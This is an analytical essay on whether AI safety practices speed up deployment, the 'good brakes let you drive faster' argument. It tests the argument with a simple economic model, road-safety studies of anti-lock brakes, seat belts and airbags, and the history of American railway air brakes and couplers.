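# Do safety practices speed up AI deployment? Testing the "good brakes let you drive faster" argument

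## What does the "good brakes" argument claim, and who makes it?

People who make the "good brakes" argument claim that safety work on artificial intelligence speeds up the technology's spread rather than slowing it, much as good brakes let a driver go faster. Officials in Washington and Beijing have used the argument, and so have newspaper columnists. The comparison with cars predates all of them.

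Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models; Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best known. They race one another, but they also spend time and money on safety practices, meaning anything that makes harm less likely: testing, safeguards, monitoring, security, alignment training (teaching a model to act as its makers intend), or holding a model back. If the argument is true and these practices speed labs up, labs should want them for selfish reasons, and governments would hardly need to push. If the practices slow labs down, a lab in a race is unlikely to accept the delay voluntarily.

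### From cartels to AI policy

In 1942 the economist Joseph Schumpeter wrote in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* that cars travel "faster than they otherwise would because they are provided with brakes". He was defending monopolistic practices, not safety measures. These practices included patents and trade secrets, as well as the price strategies and cartel agreements that most economists of his day condemned. He reasoned that firms in industries that change quickly and unpredictably often won't make long-term investments without some protection, because a rival's new product could ruin them before they earn their money back. A restriction that seems to reduce output at a given moment may therefore be part of a long expansion that would have been smaller without it.

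Schumpeter also thought that restraint might produce more total growth than an uncontrolled rush "studded with catastrophes", which is close to what some people now write about AI. But his remark about brakes is an analogy, which he uses in the chapter to show that the idea contains no paradox, and it isn't evidence that any particular restriction sped anything up. An established firm that wants protection from competitors also has an obvious reason to like the analogy.

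Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, made the AI version of the argument in 2024 when he presented a new memorandum on AI to military officers and intelligence staff. In *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security* (2024), he said trustworthy systems would let the government move faster because "uncertainty breeds caution", and people who doubt that a system is safe and reliable are slower to experiment with it and adopt it. He called the point "a little bit counterintuitive" and added that early safety standards had let trains run faster.

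Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser for AI, made the argument more broadly that December in an interview at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Asked whether the administration's AI documents contradicted one another, since some were about protection and others about acceleration, he replied that "you can go faster when you go safer", according to the transcript, CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024). He took his best evidence from "basically every other previous paradigm of technology", naming railways and aviation. He was talking mostly about standards and rules without the force of regulation, so his claim does not automatically cover a law that forbids a release.

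A month later, the Chinese vice-premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in Davos that without control of the brakes "we can't confidently press the accelerator" (Cao, 2025, *Chinese vice premier calls for responsible AI global governance*).

By September 2026 the argument had become a warning. Financial Times columnist John Thornhill stated it in the headline of a column that also ran in Singapore, The Straits Times' *Going faster will only slow AI down* (2026). Thornhill argues that the greatest risk for people who want to accelerate AI is a disaster, which weak safeguards make more likely. Public anger would then lead to excessively strict regulation, and progress would stall. He pointed to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, after which, as safety advocates recall it, public fear froze the building of new plants for the rest of the century. He also cited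 a Gallup poll in which 60% of Americans favoured regulating the industry and only 7% agreed with putting speed of development ahead of safety rules. The poll measured public opinion before any disaster, so it doesn't show how governments would act after one, or whether they would punish the whole industry or only the careless firm.

Four days after Thornhill's column, Venkatesh Rao (2026) addressed the same people from their own side in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, subtitled "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". A security adviser, a Chinese vice-premier and an accelerationist have all used the argument, but it is somewhat loose, because they are not all claiming the same thing.

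### The case against

One objection is that safety work takes time, and in a race any time a lab loses helps its rivals. Fortune (2026) reported in July that, according to experts, no single company can credibly slow down on its own, because it would risk falling behind less cautious rivals. The labs wanted neutral, government-backed guidance that would hold every company to the same rules at the same time. This is awkward for the good brakes argument, because if every safety practice made the lab that adopted it faster, no lab would need its competitors to adopt it too.

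Thornhill answers two complaints from accelerationists. The first is that the leading labs, they suspect, want regulation to shut out smaller competitors. He grants that this may be partly true, but replies that nobody lets drug companies sell untested medicines merely because licensing hampers competition. The second is that the United States must beat China. Thornhill replies that any American lead would be temporary, and cites the technology analyst Dan Wang, who has suggested that Beijing may be happy to let Washington stumble first and then apply the technology more widely. That may reassure a country, but it does little for a lab whose customers can switch to a competitor next month.

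A different objection is that brakes exist to stop the car. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes on this subject in a personal capacity, provides the clearest terms for this objection in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026). He distinguishes three abilities that people often group together as "safety". Safety progress is the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely. Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how much risk a given kind of development involves. Capability restraint, which he describes as "building the brakes", is the ability to steer or hold back development when safety requires it.

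Carlsmith's earlier essay, *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, gives a simple model of how safety progress, risk evaluation and restraint fit together. Every developer has a capability frontier, which is the most powerful system it has built so far, and a safety range, which runs up to the most powerful system it could build safely. The task is to keep the frontier inside the range. Safety progress widens the range and makes it easier to build a given level of capability safely. Risk evaluation shows where the range ends, and restraint means not going past that point in the meantime. Carlsmith compares the task to exploring a dark cave with patches of toxic slime. Safety progress is a lamp that melts the slime, risk evaluation is a flashlight, and restraint is standing still until the slime has gone.

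In these terms, the good brakes argument is most plausible for safety progress, since a wider safety range lets a lab go further without stopping. Risk evaluation could speed up or slow down deployment, depending on whether it finds serious risks. Restraint delays deployment while a lab is exercising it, but being able to exercise it may still speed up a release. A lab that knows it can withdraw a model within the hour may be willing to release it earlier, and Ding's remark about the accelerator fits that case well. But a lab that never uses this ability, however serious the risks, gets no safety from it, and the delays from using it count towards the total time that deployment takes.

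Carlsmith accepts that restraint delays the benefits of AI, but defends it because the alternative may be human extinction. Some people inside the labs have come to similar views about the near future. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who believes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. He hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become commonplace until the industry has shared safety bars.

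How much a lab loses by slowing down depends on what its rivals do. Carlsmith distinguishes "burning a lead", where a lab that is ahead spends its advantage on safety without falling behind, from "dropping out of the race", where it slows down and rivals pass it. He also doubts that a race must always end with everyone rushing. In an example with invented numbers, two countries could build superintelligence. Each estimates a 50% chance of extinction if it builds it first, 60% if its competitor does, and 10% if neither rushes. A country that expects its competitor to rush then has reason to rush as well. A country that expects its competitor to hold back would add 40 percentage points of extinction risk by rushing, and may well prefer to wait. So it can be stable for both to rush or for both to hold back. He warns that real players may not believe in the danger, in which case they will rush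 whatever the others do. The example shows that the objection about rivals is weaker against a common rule than against one lab's restraint, but it doesn't show that safety makes anyone faster.

### Four routes and three speeds

Safety could add speed in four ways, and they need different evidence.

- On the engineering route, the same speed becomes less dangerous, so a higher speed becomes acceptable. A lab that can catch and undo an AI agent's mistakes lets the agent work for a day without supervision instead of an hour.
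- On the permission route, customers, insurers or regulators allow what they would otherwise refuse. A bank's compliance office approves a model after reading the results of outside tests.
- The setback route runs through accidents that do not happen. A lab finds a dangerous flaw before release and so avoids a recall that would have cost it half a year.
- On the quality route, the technique that makes a product safer also makes it work better. Training that discourages a model from inventing facts gives its users answers they can rely on.

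Ding described the engineering route. Sullivan's cautious officials are mainly an example of the permission route, although in their case the users themselves withhold permission. Thornhill's column is about setbacks, and his claim could be correct even if safeguards never sped anything up in an ordinary year. The quality route has the least to do with brakes, since it doesn't depend on people fearing a danger or on a lab needing anyone's consent. Proof that trains ran faster with better brakes would support the engineering route but would not help answer the question about the bank's compliance office.

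"Speed" is just as ambiguous. Development speed is how fast models improve, release speed is how soon a lab offers a finished model to users, and adoption speed is how fast users take it up. Sullivan cared most about adoption. He warned that the United States could have the best models and still lose its advantage to competitors who deployed theirs more quickly. Pachocki was talking about development, so both men can be right.

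Safety probably limits AI adoption in some fields. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, describes high-stakes areas where AI use lags decades behind invention, and gives safety as a major reason. One of its examples is a tool from the hospital-software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed highly accurate in internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed physicians with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics, so its predictions relied partly on doctors' existing suspicions.

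In a field like that, confidence in the product may be the binding constraint, meaning that easing any other limit would not speed up adoption. If hospitals are holding back because they doubt a model's reliability, a more capable model won't spread any faster, but a better way of testing models before use might help a great deal. Elsewhere the constraint may be computing power, price, or the time staff need to learn a new system, and then extra safety work won't speed up deployment, however good it is.

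Sometimes the safety practice is itself what limits how soon a lab can release a model. A release gate is a rule, voluntary or legal, that a model may not be trained, used or released until it meets some safety condition. Suppose a lab's gate requires eight weeks of tests, and its engineers find a way to run them in four. The lab can truthfully say that better safety engineering brought its release forward by four weeks, but it still releases four weeks later than an identical lab with no gate.

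It also matters whether the argument is about one company's speed or the whole industry's. If one lab delays a model and its customers go to a competitor, the lab loses time but the industry loses almost none. A careful lab may also spare the whole industry a backlash while bearing the burden alone. Thornhill writes about the industry, while the experts in Fortune were talking about a single company, so they disagree much less than they appear to. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has tried to connect the company and the industry with the idea of a "race to the top", in which one lab's safety practices put pressure on the others to match them.

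### What a fair test needs

Schumpeter's phrase "than they otherwise would" makes the argument hard to test. Finding out whether a safety practice added speed requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without the practice, all else being equal. Researchers call this unobserved alternative the counterfactual.

In Buchanan's railway example, there were many accidents, companies and government set standards, and then trains went faster. This sequence doesn't establish that the standards led to the faster trains, because other explanations also fit. Engines and track may have improved over the same years. Or the spread of railways may have led to the safety measures, since a technology that is already spreading has more accidents, attracts more attention from legislators and earns more money to spend on precautions. There is also a selection effect, a misleading pattern that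 comes from which cases are in the sample. People remember trains and airliners because they spread, but speeches seldom mention a technology that its makers made perfectly safe and that failed because of the expense.

Adoption of a technology can speed up after a safety rule even if the rule itself slowed adoption. Suppose the number of users grows by 30% a year before a new standard and by 40% a year after it, so the standard appears to have helped. If falling prices would have raised growth to 50% without the standard, then the standard reduced annual growth by ten percentage points, and a before-and-after comparison would not show this.

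The same reasoning applies to Thornhill's nuclear example. An accident caused a later halt in construction only to the extent that utilities would otherwise have kept ordering plants.

"We know what has happened in each historical case," Schumpeter wrote in defence of cartels. To judge whether a safety practice sped up deployment, we also need to estimate what would have happened without it. We can do this by comparing similar firms of which only some adopted the practice, by comparing places that a rule reached years apart, or, best of all, by running an experiment that assigns the practice at random. Each of these methods can mislead. For example, if the firms that adopted a practice were already richer and better run, the practice may have contributed nothing to their speed.

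## When does a better brake make a driver go faster, and does the danger then fall?

In 1938, four years before Schumpeter wrote about brakes, Gibson and Crooks argued that more efficient brakes "will not in themselves make driving the automobile any safer". They reasoned that a driver soon learns that the car stops in a shorter distance, and then leaves only the same relative margin as before. Vrolix (2006) quotes the passage at the start of *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*, a review of how drivers respond to safety measures.

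Schumpeter and his two predecessors can all be right, because a driver with better brakes may go faster and be no safer. A simple model helps to separate the question of whether brakes add speed from the question of whether they reduce danger. The model has one driver and no competitors, and it covers only the engineering route.

### One driver and one set of brakes

Call the driver's speed v, and suppose that each unit of speed is worth B to the driver. The chance of an accident is v²/q, where q is the quality of the brakes, so the chance rises with the square of the speed and falls as the brakes improve. An accident causes a total loss of L. The driver bears a share s of that loss, and other people bear the rest. The driver picks the speed that makes this as large as possible:

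Bv − sLv²/q

Going from a speed of 1 to a speed of 2 doubles the benefit but quadruples the expected loss, so beyond some point more speed isn't worth having. The driver reaches that point when a little more speed would add exactly as much expected loss as benefit, which happens when B = 2sLv/q. The best speed is therefore:

v = Bq/(2sL)

Suppose B is 20, L is 1,000, and the driver bears the whole loss, so s is 1. With brakes of quality 100, the best speed is 1. The driver gets a benefit of 20 and has a 1% chance of losing 1,000, an expected loss of 10, which leaves a net gain of 10. Now suppose better brakes raise q to 200. If the driver stayed at a speed of 1, the accident chance would halve to 0.5% and the net gain would be 15. But at a speed of 2, the benefit is 40 and the expected loss is 20, for a net gain of 20, so the driver speeds up. The accident chance is now 4/200, or 2%, twice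 what it was with the worse brakes.

The good brakes argument is true of this driver, even though the danger has doubled. Driving faster is still a reasonable choice, because the benefit of the extra speed outweighs the extra risk.

Whether the new brakes make driving more dangerous depends on whether we count accidents per hour or per mile. If v²/q is the chance of an accident in an hour of driving, the faster car is twice as likely to have an accident each hour, but it also covers twice the distance, so the chance per mile is the same as before. The same ambiguity applies to AI labs. If a lab's agents carry out twice as many tasks and make serious mistakes at the same rate per task, the number of serious mistakes doubles.

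The result also depends on the assumed formula for the risk. It still holds if the risk climbs more steeply with speed. If the accident chance is v³/q, doubling q raises both the speed and the accident chance by about 41%. But the result can reverse if the road also has hazards that are equally dangerous at any speed, and better brakes help with those too. Suppose the accident chance is (v² + 6)/q and the driver has to make the trip in any case. The extra term doesn't vary with speed, so it doesn't affect the choice of speed, and doubling q still raises the driver's speed from 1 to 2. The accident chance, however, falls from 7% to 5%, because most of the original danger didn't depend on speed.

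Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) use a more general version of this model in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*. In it, a driver who gets an airbag may take the whole benefit as safety, all of it as faster driving, or some of each, and may even end up less safe than before. They conclude that we can't tell from theory which of these will happen.

### A driver who already wants to go faster

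Suppose the risk again takes its original form, v²/q, but the driver bears only a quarter of the loss (s = 1/4) and the engine limits the speed to 3. With the old brakes, the formula gives a best speed of 4, so the driver goes at 3 and has a 9% chance of an accident. With the new brakes, the best speed rises to 8, but the driver still goes at 3, and the accident chance falls to 4.5%.

The better brakes have made the driver safer but no faster, because the engine was what limited the car's speed. Better brakes add speed only when fear of an accident was what held the driver back.

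In intermediate cases, improving the brakes can first raise the danger slightly and then lower it. If the driver bears half the loss, the best speed with the old brakes is 2, and the accident chance is 4%. Doubling the quality of the brakes to 200 makes the driver want a speed of 4, but the car can only reach 3, where the accident chance is 4.5%. Doubling the quality again, to 400, adds no speed and cuts the accident chance to 2.25%.

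A frontier lab is in the same position if computing power limits how fast it can release models and it expects to pay for only a small part of any harm it causes. Better safeguards will then make its models less dangerous without speeding up their release. That would be a good reason for the public to want the safeguards, but under the good brakes argument the lab should want them because they let it deploy faster.

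The lab may also not want to pay for them. In the example with s at 1/4, the new brakes reduce the total expected loss from 90 to 45, but only a quarter of that saving, 11.25, goes to the driver. A driver who cared only about that share would refuse to pay 20 for brakes that save 45 in total. Matthes (2013) found in German accident data that anti-lock brakes and electronic stability systems reduced the damage in accidents that other drivers caused, and concluded that drivers in an unregulated market would probably buy too few of them.

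### What drivers did with anti-lock brakes

Risk compensation means taking more risk because a safety measure has made each risky act less dangerous. Road-safety researchers usually treat it as a problem, but the engineering route depends on it, because better brakes lead to faster driving only if drivers respond to them.

Anti-lock brakes keep the wheels from locking during hard braking, so the driver can still steer. Aschenbrenner and Biehl (1994), in *Improved safety through improved technical measures*, tested them in Munich by randomly assigning taxi drivers to cabs with or without the system. Researchers usually have to separate who chooses to buy a safety device from how people drive once they have it (Hoy, 2023). Random assignment removed this selection effect because the drivers did not choose whether to have anti-lock brakes.

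Vrolix reports that the cabs were of the same make and otherwise identical. Aschenbrenner and Biehl collected accident records from 1981 to 1983, and studied the drivers' behaviour and attitudes in 1985 and 1986. The cabs with anti-lock brakes had slightly more accidents, but the difference was small enough to be chance. Their drivers went faster, turned more sharply, kept to their lanes less accurately and braked violently more often. Another year of records again showed no overall difference in the number or severity of accidents, but the cabs with anti-lock brakes had more accidents on slippery roads, where those brakes should have helped most.

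So the Munich drivers seem to have used most or all of the benefit to drive faster and more roughly. Aschenbrenner and Biehl were testing the psychologist Gerald Wilde's theory of risk homeostasis. It holds that people adjust their behaviour to return to the level of risk they are willing to accept, so a safety device makes no lasting difference unless it changes that level. The Munich accident figures fit the theory, but taxi drivers are unusual. They drive all day, so they have plenty of time to learn what their brakes can do, and they can earn more by finishing each trip sooner.

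Vrolix also describes a study of taxis running between Oslo and its airport that supports the same conclusion. Researchers filmed the traffic and found that taxis with anti-lock brakes followed the vehicle in front by an average of 2.2 seconds, compared with 2.8 seconds for taxis without them.

The US road-safety agency, NHTSA, looked for the same behaviour in more ordinary driving and didn't find it. In *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.2*, Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues (2002) lent drivers cars fitted with recording instruments for two months, with anti-lock brakes in one month and conventional brakes in the other. Brake type made no significant difference to speed, acceleration, following distance or lane changes. The study had few drivers, so it could have missed a modest effect, though the same instruments recorded the expected differences between age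 groups.

Drivers may not have known enough to adapt. Mazzae and colleagues summarise an earlier closed-course experiment in which people drove faster with anti-lock brakes after the experimenters had explained the benefits and let them practise emergency stops for half an hour. Hardly anyone gets such training with a new car. In an NHTSA telephone survey, many drivers didn't know what anti-lock brakes did, and 18% didn't know whether their vehicle had them.

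Accident figures that fail to improve with better brakes are weak evidence that drivers are compensating by taking more risks, unless someone has observed how they drive. One analysis of US crashes found that anti-lock brakes were associated with 24% fewer fatal collisions between vehicles on wet roads, but 28% more fatal crashes in which a single car ran off the road. Faster driving might explain the increase, but so might poor use of the brakes. TRL, a British research laboratory, found more accidents among women and older men driving cars with anti-lock brakes, and suggested that some drivers can't benefit from the system, perhaps because they don't press the pedal hard enough. In one NHTSA track test, only 32% of drivers on dry pavement triggered the system when a foam car suddenly appeared in front of them.

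### Peltzman, airbags and seat belts

The best-known claim about risk compensation concerns a package of measures. In the mid-1960s the US government began to require seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns, stronger windscreens, dual braking systems and padded instrument panels. The economist Sam Peltzman used accident rates from before the rules to project how many people would have died without them, and compared the projection with actual deaths, using data from 1947 to 1972. He was most confident that regulation "has not affected the highway death rate" (quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation*, 2023). He also found that deaths had shifted from people in cars to pedestrians, and that accidents involving only property damage had increased. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), he judged the evidence broadly consistent with drivers taking more risks.

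Peltzman's finding depends entirely on his projection of deaths without the rules. If deaths would have risen faster than he projected, the rules saved lives that his method didn't detect. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, noted that Peltzman worked from trends in published death figures, while several other researchers had found that seat belts and the new car designs substantially reduced deaths among people in crashes. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, estimated Peltzman's model again with richer data and found that the rules had reduced deaths considerably, with little or no sign of compensation. Two other economists, Crandall and Graham, extended the data to 1981 and, according to Vrolix, found some additional deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, but far too few to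 cancel out the lives saved inside cars. Some compensation may well have happened, but Peltzman's claim that it wiped out the whole benefit looks wrong.

National totals can't show which drivers had the safer cars. Winston and colleagues therefore followed 1,307 drivers in Washington State from 1992 to 1996, when buyers could still choose whether to have airbags or anti-lock brakes. In that time, 271 of the drivers moved to a car with an airbag and 270 to a car with anti-lock brakes. People who bought these features tended to be cautious already, so the researchers used a statistical model to try to allow for that. They found that neither device had a significant effect on collisions or injuries, and concluded that drivers had traded the extra safety for quicker trips.

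That conclusion is stronger than their data. They had no measurements of how fast anyone drove, so they inferred the quicker trips from an apparent lack of safety benefit, and there may have been a benefit. Their central estimate is that airbags reduced the chance of a visible injury or worse by about 20%, with a standard error of 25 percentage points, which is compatible with anything from a very large benefit to a moderate harm. The original sample contained only 16 accidents of that severity. They compare the 20% with an engineering forecast of up to 40% and infer that drivers offset much of the benefit. But elsewhere the paper gives the forecast as 20% for injuries and up to 40% for deaths. If those figures are right, the central estimate matches the forecast for injuries, and there is no shortfall for driver behavior to explain.

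Seat belts have been studied the most. They don't directly protect pedestrians or cyclists, so if belts make people drive more carelessly, more pedestrians and cyclists should die as more drivers buckle up. Some research has found this. In Britain, which made belts compulsory in 1983, one analysis in Vrolix's review found 23% fewer casualties among car drivers, but about 8% more deaths among pedestrians and 13% more among cyclists. The researchers cautioned that other causes might have contributed. In a Dutch motorway trial, people who didn't normally wear belts drove faster when made to wear one.

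Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, had a better way of isolating the effect of belts. American states passed their belt laws in different years, mostly for political reasons that had little to do with recent deaths. Cohen and Einav used figures on belt use and deaths for the 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997, and looked at the changes in belt use that came from the laws. Laws that let police stop a car because someone wasn't wearing a belt raised use by about 22 percentage points, while laws that let them issue a fine only after stopping the car for something else raised it by about 11.

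Higher belt use reduced deaths among people in cars and had no significant effect on deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Cohen and Einav also showed why some earlier researchers had found that drivers compensate for belts by driving less carefully. In a simple comparison across states, more belt use went along with more deaths both inside and outside cars, probably because people are more likely to wear belts where the roads are dangerous. That pattern disappeared when they compared each state with itself over time. In one version of their analysis, the stricter laws went along with about 8% more deaths among people outside cars. This result remained unexplained, but they doubted that careless driving was the cause, because the result vanished in another version and didn't match the results for actual belt use.

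The finding that belt laws save car occupants' lives has held up. Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, reproduced the original estimates and added 22 years of data. According to FORRT's entry on *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, their updated estimate is that the stricter laws are associated with 5 to 9% fewer deaths among vehicle occupants.

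### Which safety measures invite compensation

The one-driver model doesn't predict this difference between brakes and belts. A belt reduces the loss from an accident, and if L falls from 1,000 to 500 in the first example, the driver doubles the speed to 2 and the accident chance rises from 1% to 4%. By this model, belts should have caused many more crashes, but Cohen and Einav found no such increase. The model leaves out that drivers respond to the danger they perceive. Someone with better brakes or winter tyres feels the car grip every time it slows down, whereas a belt feels the same at any speed until there is a crash.

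Several researchers in Vrolix's review similarly conclude that drivers compensate more for measures that prevent accidents than for measures that make accidents less harmful. The evidence on airbags is mixed. The economists Peterson, Hoffer and Millner found that injury claims rose after carmakers fitted airbags to particular models, which suggests that drivers became more aggressive. But Winston and colleagues note that Hoffer and another colleague, Harless, later questioned whether that result came from including rental cars.

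James Hedlund proposed four conditions for compensation: people must notice the safety measure, be affected by it, have a reason to change their behaviour, and be free to do so. Rune Elvik added that compensation is more likely when the measure changes the danger a lot. These are rules of thumb drawn from studies that often disagree, but they fit the main results here fairly well. The Munich taxi drivers met all four of Hedlund's conditions, while many people in NHTSA's survey would not have met the first.

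Drivers can also compensate by paying less attention, rather than driving faster, because they feel safer. Aschenbrenner and Biehl identified this as one of the mechanisms. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance from the one ahead, seems to have a similar effect. In a test-track study of 18 drivers that Vrolix describes, people using it were about a third less likely to react in time when the brake lights of the car in front came on. Drivers who respond this way lose some of the added safety without arriving any earlier.

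Something similar could happen with AI agents. Suppose a lab builds a tool that can undo an agent's mistakes within minutes. Its engineers see the tool work every day, have an obvious reason to let the agent run longer, and are usually free to do so. By Hedlund's conditions, the tool is likely to add speed and lose some of its safety benefit. The engineers might also check the agent's work less carefully, which would add risk without necessarily adding speed. Better protection against model theft is more like a seat belt, because most staff would hardly notice it day to day, so there is less reason to expect them to release anything sooner because of it. A strict release gate would also limit compensation, by reducing the lab's freedom to release earlier when a safeguard improves.

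## Did brakes and couplers make the railways faster?

Ben Buchanan and Jake Sullivan both cited railways in support of the good brakes argument. American railways fitted air brakes to nearly all their passenger trains within about ten years of the invention. Fitting them to freight trains took about thirty years and required an act of Congress. The act also required automatic couplers, so workers no longer had to stand between moving cars to join them. In the two decades when freight trains got both devices, average train speeds hardly changed.

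### How trains stopped before the air brake

On early trains, brakemen tightened each brake by hand. When the engine driver saw danger, he blew the whistle, and brakemen along the train set the brakes one car at a time. On freight trains they worked on the roofs of the cars. At 40 miles an hour a train covers almost 60 feet every second, so it could travel a long way before the last brake was on.

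*The Battle of the Brakes*, a chapter of an 1879 book on railway accidents, describes tests that engineers ran for a British royal commission in 1875. They compared hand brakes with eight newer systems on trains of a locomotive and thirteen cars. With hand brakes, trains going at an average of 47 miles an hour took 1,120 yards to stop. Of the newer systems, an air brake by the American inventor George Westinghouse clearly performed best. The commission concluded that a properly equipped train should be able to stop from that speed in about 250 yards.

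Stopping distance grows roughly with the square of speed. If brakes cut the distance by a factor of about 4.5, a train can go about twice as fast (the square root of 4.5 is 2.1) and still stop in the old distance. Based on stopping distance alone, a train that ran at 47 miles an hour with hand brakes could have run at nearly 100 with air brakes. No railway of the 1870s ran trains near that speed, because engines and track set a lower limit.

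Poor brakes hadn't kept trains slow before that, either. At the opening of the Liverpool and Manchester Railway in 1830, a train carried the fatally injured politician William Huskisson 17 miles in 25 minutes, about 41 miles an hour. Railways ran trains at such speeds for the next forty years with much the same hand brakes, and both the railways and their passengers accepted the danger.

### Air brakes on passenger trains

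Westinghouse's first air brake, which he patented in 1869, used air compressed by a pump on the locomotive. To stop the train, the driver sent the air down a pipe to a cylinder under each car, and the cylinders pressed the brake blocks against the wheels. If the pipe leaked or the train broke in two, the brakes didn't work.

The automatic version of 1872 reversed this arrangement, so that pressure in the pipe held the brakes off, as the historian Steven Usselman explains in *Air Brakes for Freight Trains* (1984). Each car got its own tank of compressed air and a device called a triple valve. To stop, the driver let air out of the pipe, and the drop in pressure made each valve send air from the tank to the brake cylinder. A broken pipe had the same effect, so a train that came apart stopped by itself. By 1880 American railways had the automatic brake on 2,211 locomotives and 7,224 cars, according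 to the Linda Hall Library's *The Transcontinental Railroad*.

In Massachusetts, adoption sped up only after a disaster. In August 1871 an express ran into the back of another train at Revere, an accident that air brakes would probably have prevented. Some managers still insisted that hand brakes were better, but the number of cars in the state with train brakes, which the driver could work from the locomotive, rose from 415 in 1872 to 997 in 1874. By 1877 the state's railway commissioners considered the change complete. Across the country, according to Usselman's figures, 7,706 of 8,079 passenger locomotives (95%) and 23,540 of 25,665 passenger cars (92%) had automatic air brakes in 1889.

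Railways adopted the passenger brake without a federal law requiring it, so it is the best railway example of a voluntary safety practice. But speed doesn't seem to have been their main motive. Usselman finds that the public was already worried about passenger safety before Westinghouse invented the brake. Accidents that killed passengers were also bad for business. This evidence fits the permission and setback routes better than the engineering route.

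British railways had the same reasons to act but moved much more slowly. At the end of 1878, only about a sixth of their passenger locomotives and a fifth of their carriages had continuous brakes, which worked along the whole train. Companies tended to choose a brake that one of their officers had invented or owned a stake in. When a carriage moved onto the line of a company that used a different system, its crew had to go back to hand brakes. The London and North Western Railway had fitted 2,052 carriages with a brake that its locomotive superintendent had helped to invent. But the Board of Trade, the government department that oversaw railways, had told the company that this was not a continuous brake.

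### Freight trains and other companies' cars

Mismatched equipment was a far bigger problem for American freight. By 1885 the railways owned over 800,000 freight cars, which travelled all over the country on other companies' lines. A car's air brake works only if the pipe runs unbroken from the locomotive to that car, so its usefulness depended on what other companies had fitted to their cars.

Suppose a railway owns 1,000 cars. At any time, half of them are away on other lines, and half the cars in its own trains belong to other companies. If it is the only company to fit air brakes, 500 of its braked cars are on lines that can't use the brakes, and the other 500 run in trains where half the cars have no air brakes. If every company fits them, all 1,000 cars run in fully braked trains. The railway pays the same amount in both cases but gets much more for it in the second, so each company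 has a reason to wait for the others.

Usselman identifies this exchange of cars as an obstacle that passenger trains had not faced. The early adoption of freight air brakes by several western railways, including the Union Pacific, the Santa Fe and the Northern Pacific, supports this explanation. These railways had long mountain descents, where hand brakes worked worst, and common ownership made it easier for them to act together. By 1891 between 75% and 80% of the Northern Pacific's freight cars had air brakes, according to notes to a history of the western railways published by Stanford University. Nationally, the figure was under 8% in 1889.

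An AI lab rarely has this problem, because it can put safeguards on its own model whatever its rivals do. If it wants a common rule, competition is a more likely reason than a need for matching parts.

Freight brakes also had a technical fault. The Master Car Builders' Association, a society of the managers who designed and bought railway cars, set up a committee to test them, and the Chicago, Burlington and Quincy Railroad hosted the trials in Iowa in 1886 and 1887. Each test train had 50 freight cars and carried instruments to record speed, stopping distance and the shock at the rear. *The Burlington Brake Trials* describes the test that the competing engineers dreaded most, a run of about two miles downhill with half the cars loaded and half empty. In another test the crew split a moving train in two. Because of a misunderstanding over orders, the rear part ran into the front part and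 damaged two cars.

In 1886 the air brakes worked too slowly for such long trains. Air escaped from the pipe only at the front, so the front cars braked well before the rear ones, which then slammed into them. After the second trials, Westinghouse widened the pipe and changed the triple valve. When the driver braked in an emergency, a pressure wave now ran down the train almost at once, and each valve let air from the pipe straight into its car's brake cylinder.

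That solved the main technical problem by the end of 1887. Yet in 1890 fewer than a tenth of freight cars had air brakes, so that problem can't have been the only reason railways were slow to adopt them.

### Couplers and the law of 1893

Railways joined most freight cars with a link and pin. A worker stood between two cars as they came together, guided an iron link into a socket and dropped a pin through it. In 1889 coupling accidents killed about 300 railway employees and injured about 6,800. Another 500 or so died in falls from trains, most of them probably brakemen.

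Inventors had offered many automatic couplers by then. According to Invention & Technology's *The Strongest Handshake In The World*, the car builders raised the question at their meetings but put it off year after year until 1885. There were too many designs to choose from, and managers who had to expand their fleets on tight budgets preferred cheap cars. The association settled on a standard type in 1887, but fewer than 8% of cars had automatic couplers in 1889, according to *Use Of Air Or Train Brakes*, a section of an old textbook on railway economics.

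A dead or injured worker cost the company little. Courts usually rejected a claim if the employer could show that the worker had accepted the risk, been partly at fault or been hurt by a colleague's mistake. Mark Aldrich's *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970* cites surveys from about 1900 which found that only about half of fatal accidents led to any payment, and that the average payment was about half a year's wages. In the one-driver model, the railway chose its equipment but bore only a small share of the loss.

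The federal government published its first railway accident statistics in 1889 and 1890, and Congress passed the Safety Appliance Act in 1893. According to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Milestones in Railroad Safety*, the act required automatic couplers, handholds, and enough air-braked cars in each train for the driver to control its speed without hand brakes. It also let a railway refuse cars from companies that hadn't complied, which reduced the matching problem. The original deadline was January 1898, but regulators extended it to August 1900 after many railways asked for more time, complaining that the depression of the mid-1890s had kept them from buying brakes.

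Aldrich gives death rates for trainmen, the workers who coupled cars and set brakes. Subtracting coupling and braking deaths from the total leaves the deaths from all other causes.

| Deaths per 1,000 American trainmen | 1889 | 1895 | 1901 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coupling cars | 1.73 | 1.20 | 0.78 |
| Braking (falls from cars, overhead obstructions) | 3.25 | 2.44 | 2.03 |
| All other causes | 3.54 | 2.81 | 4.54 |
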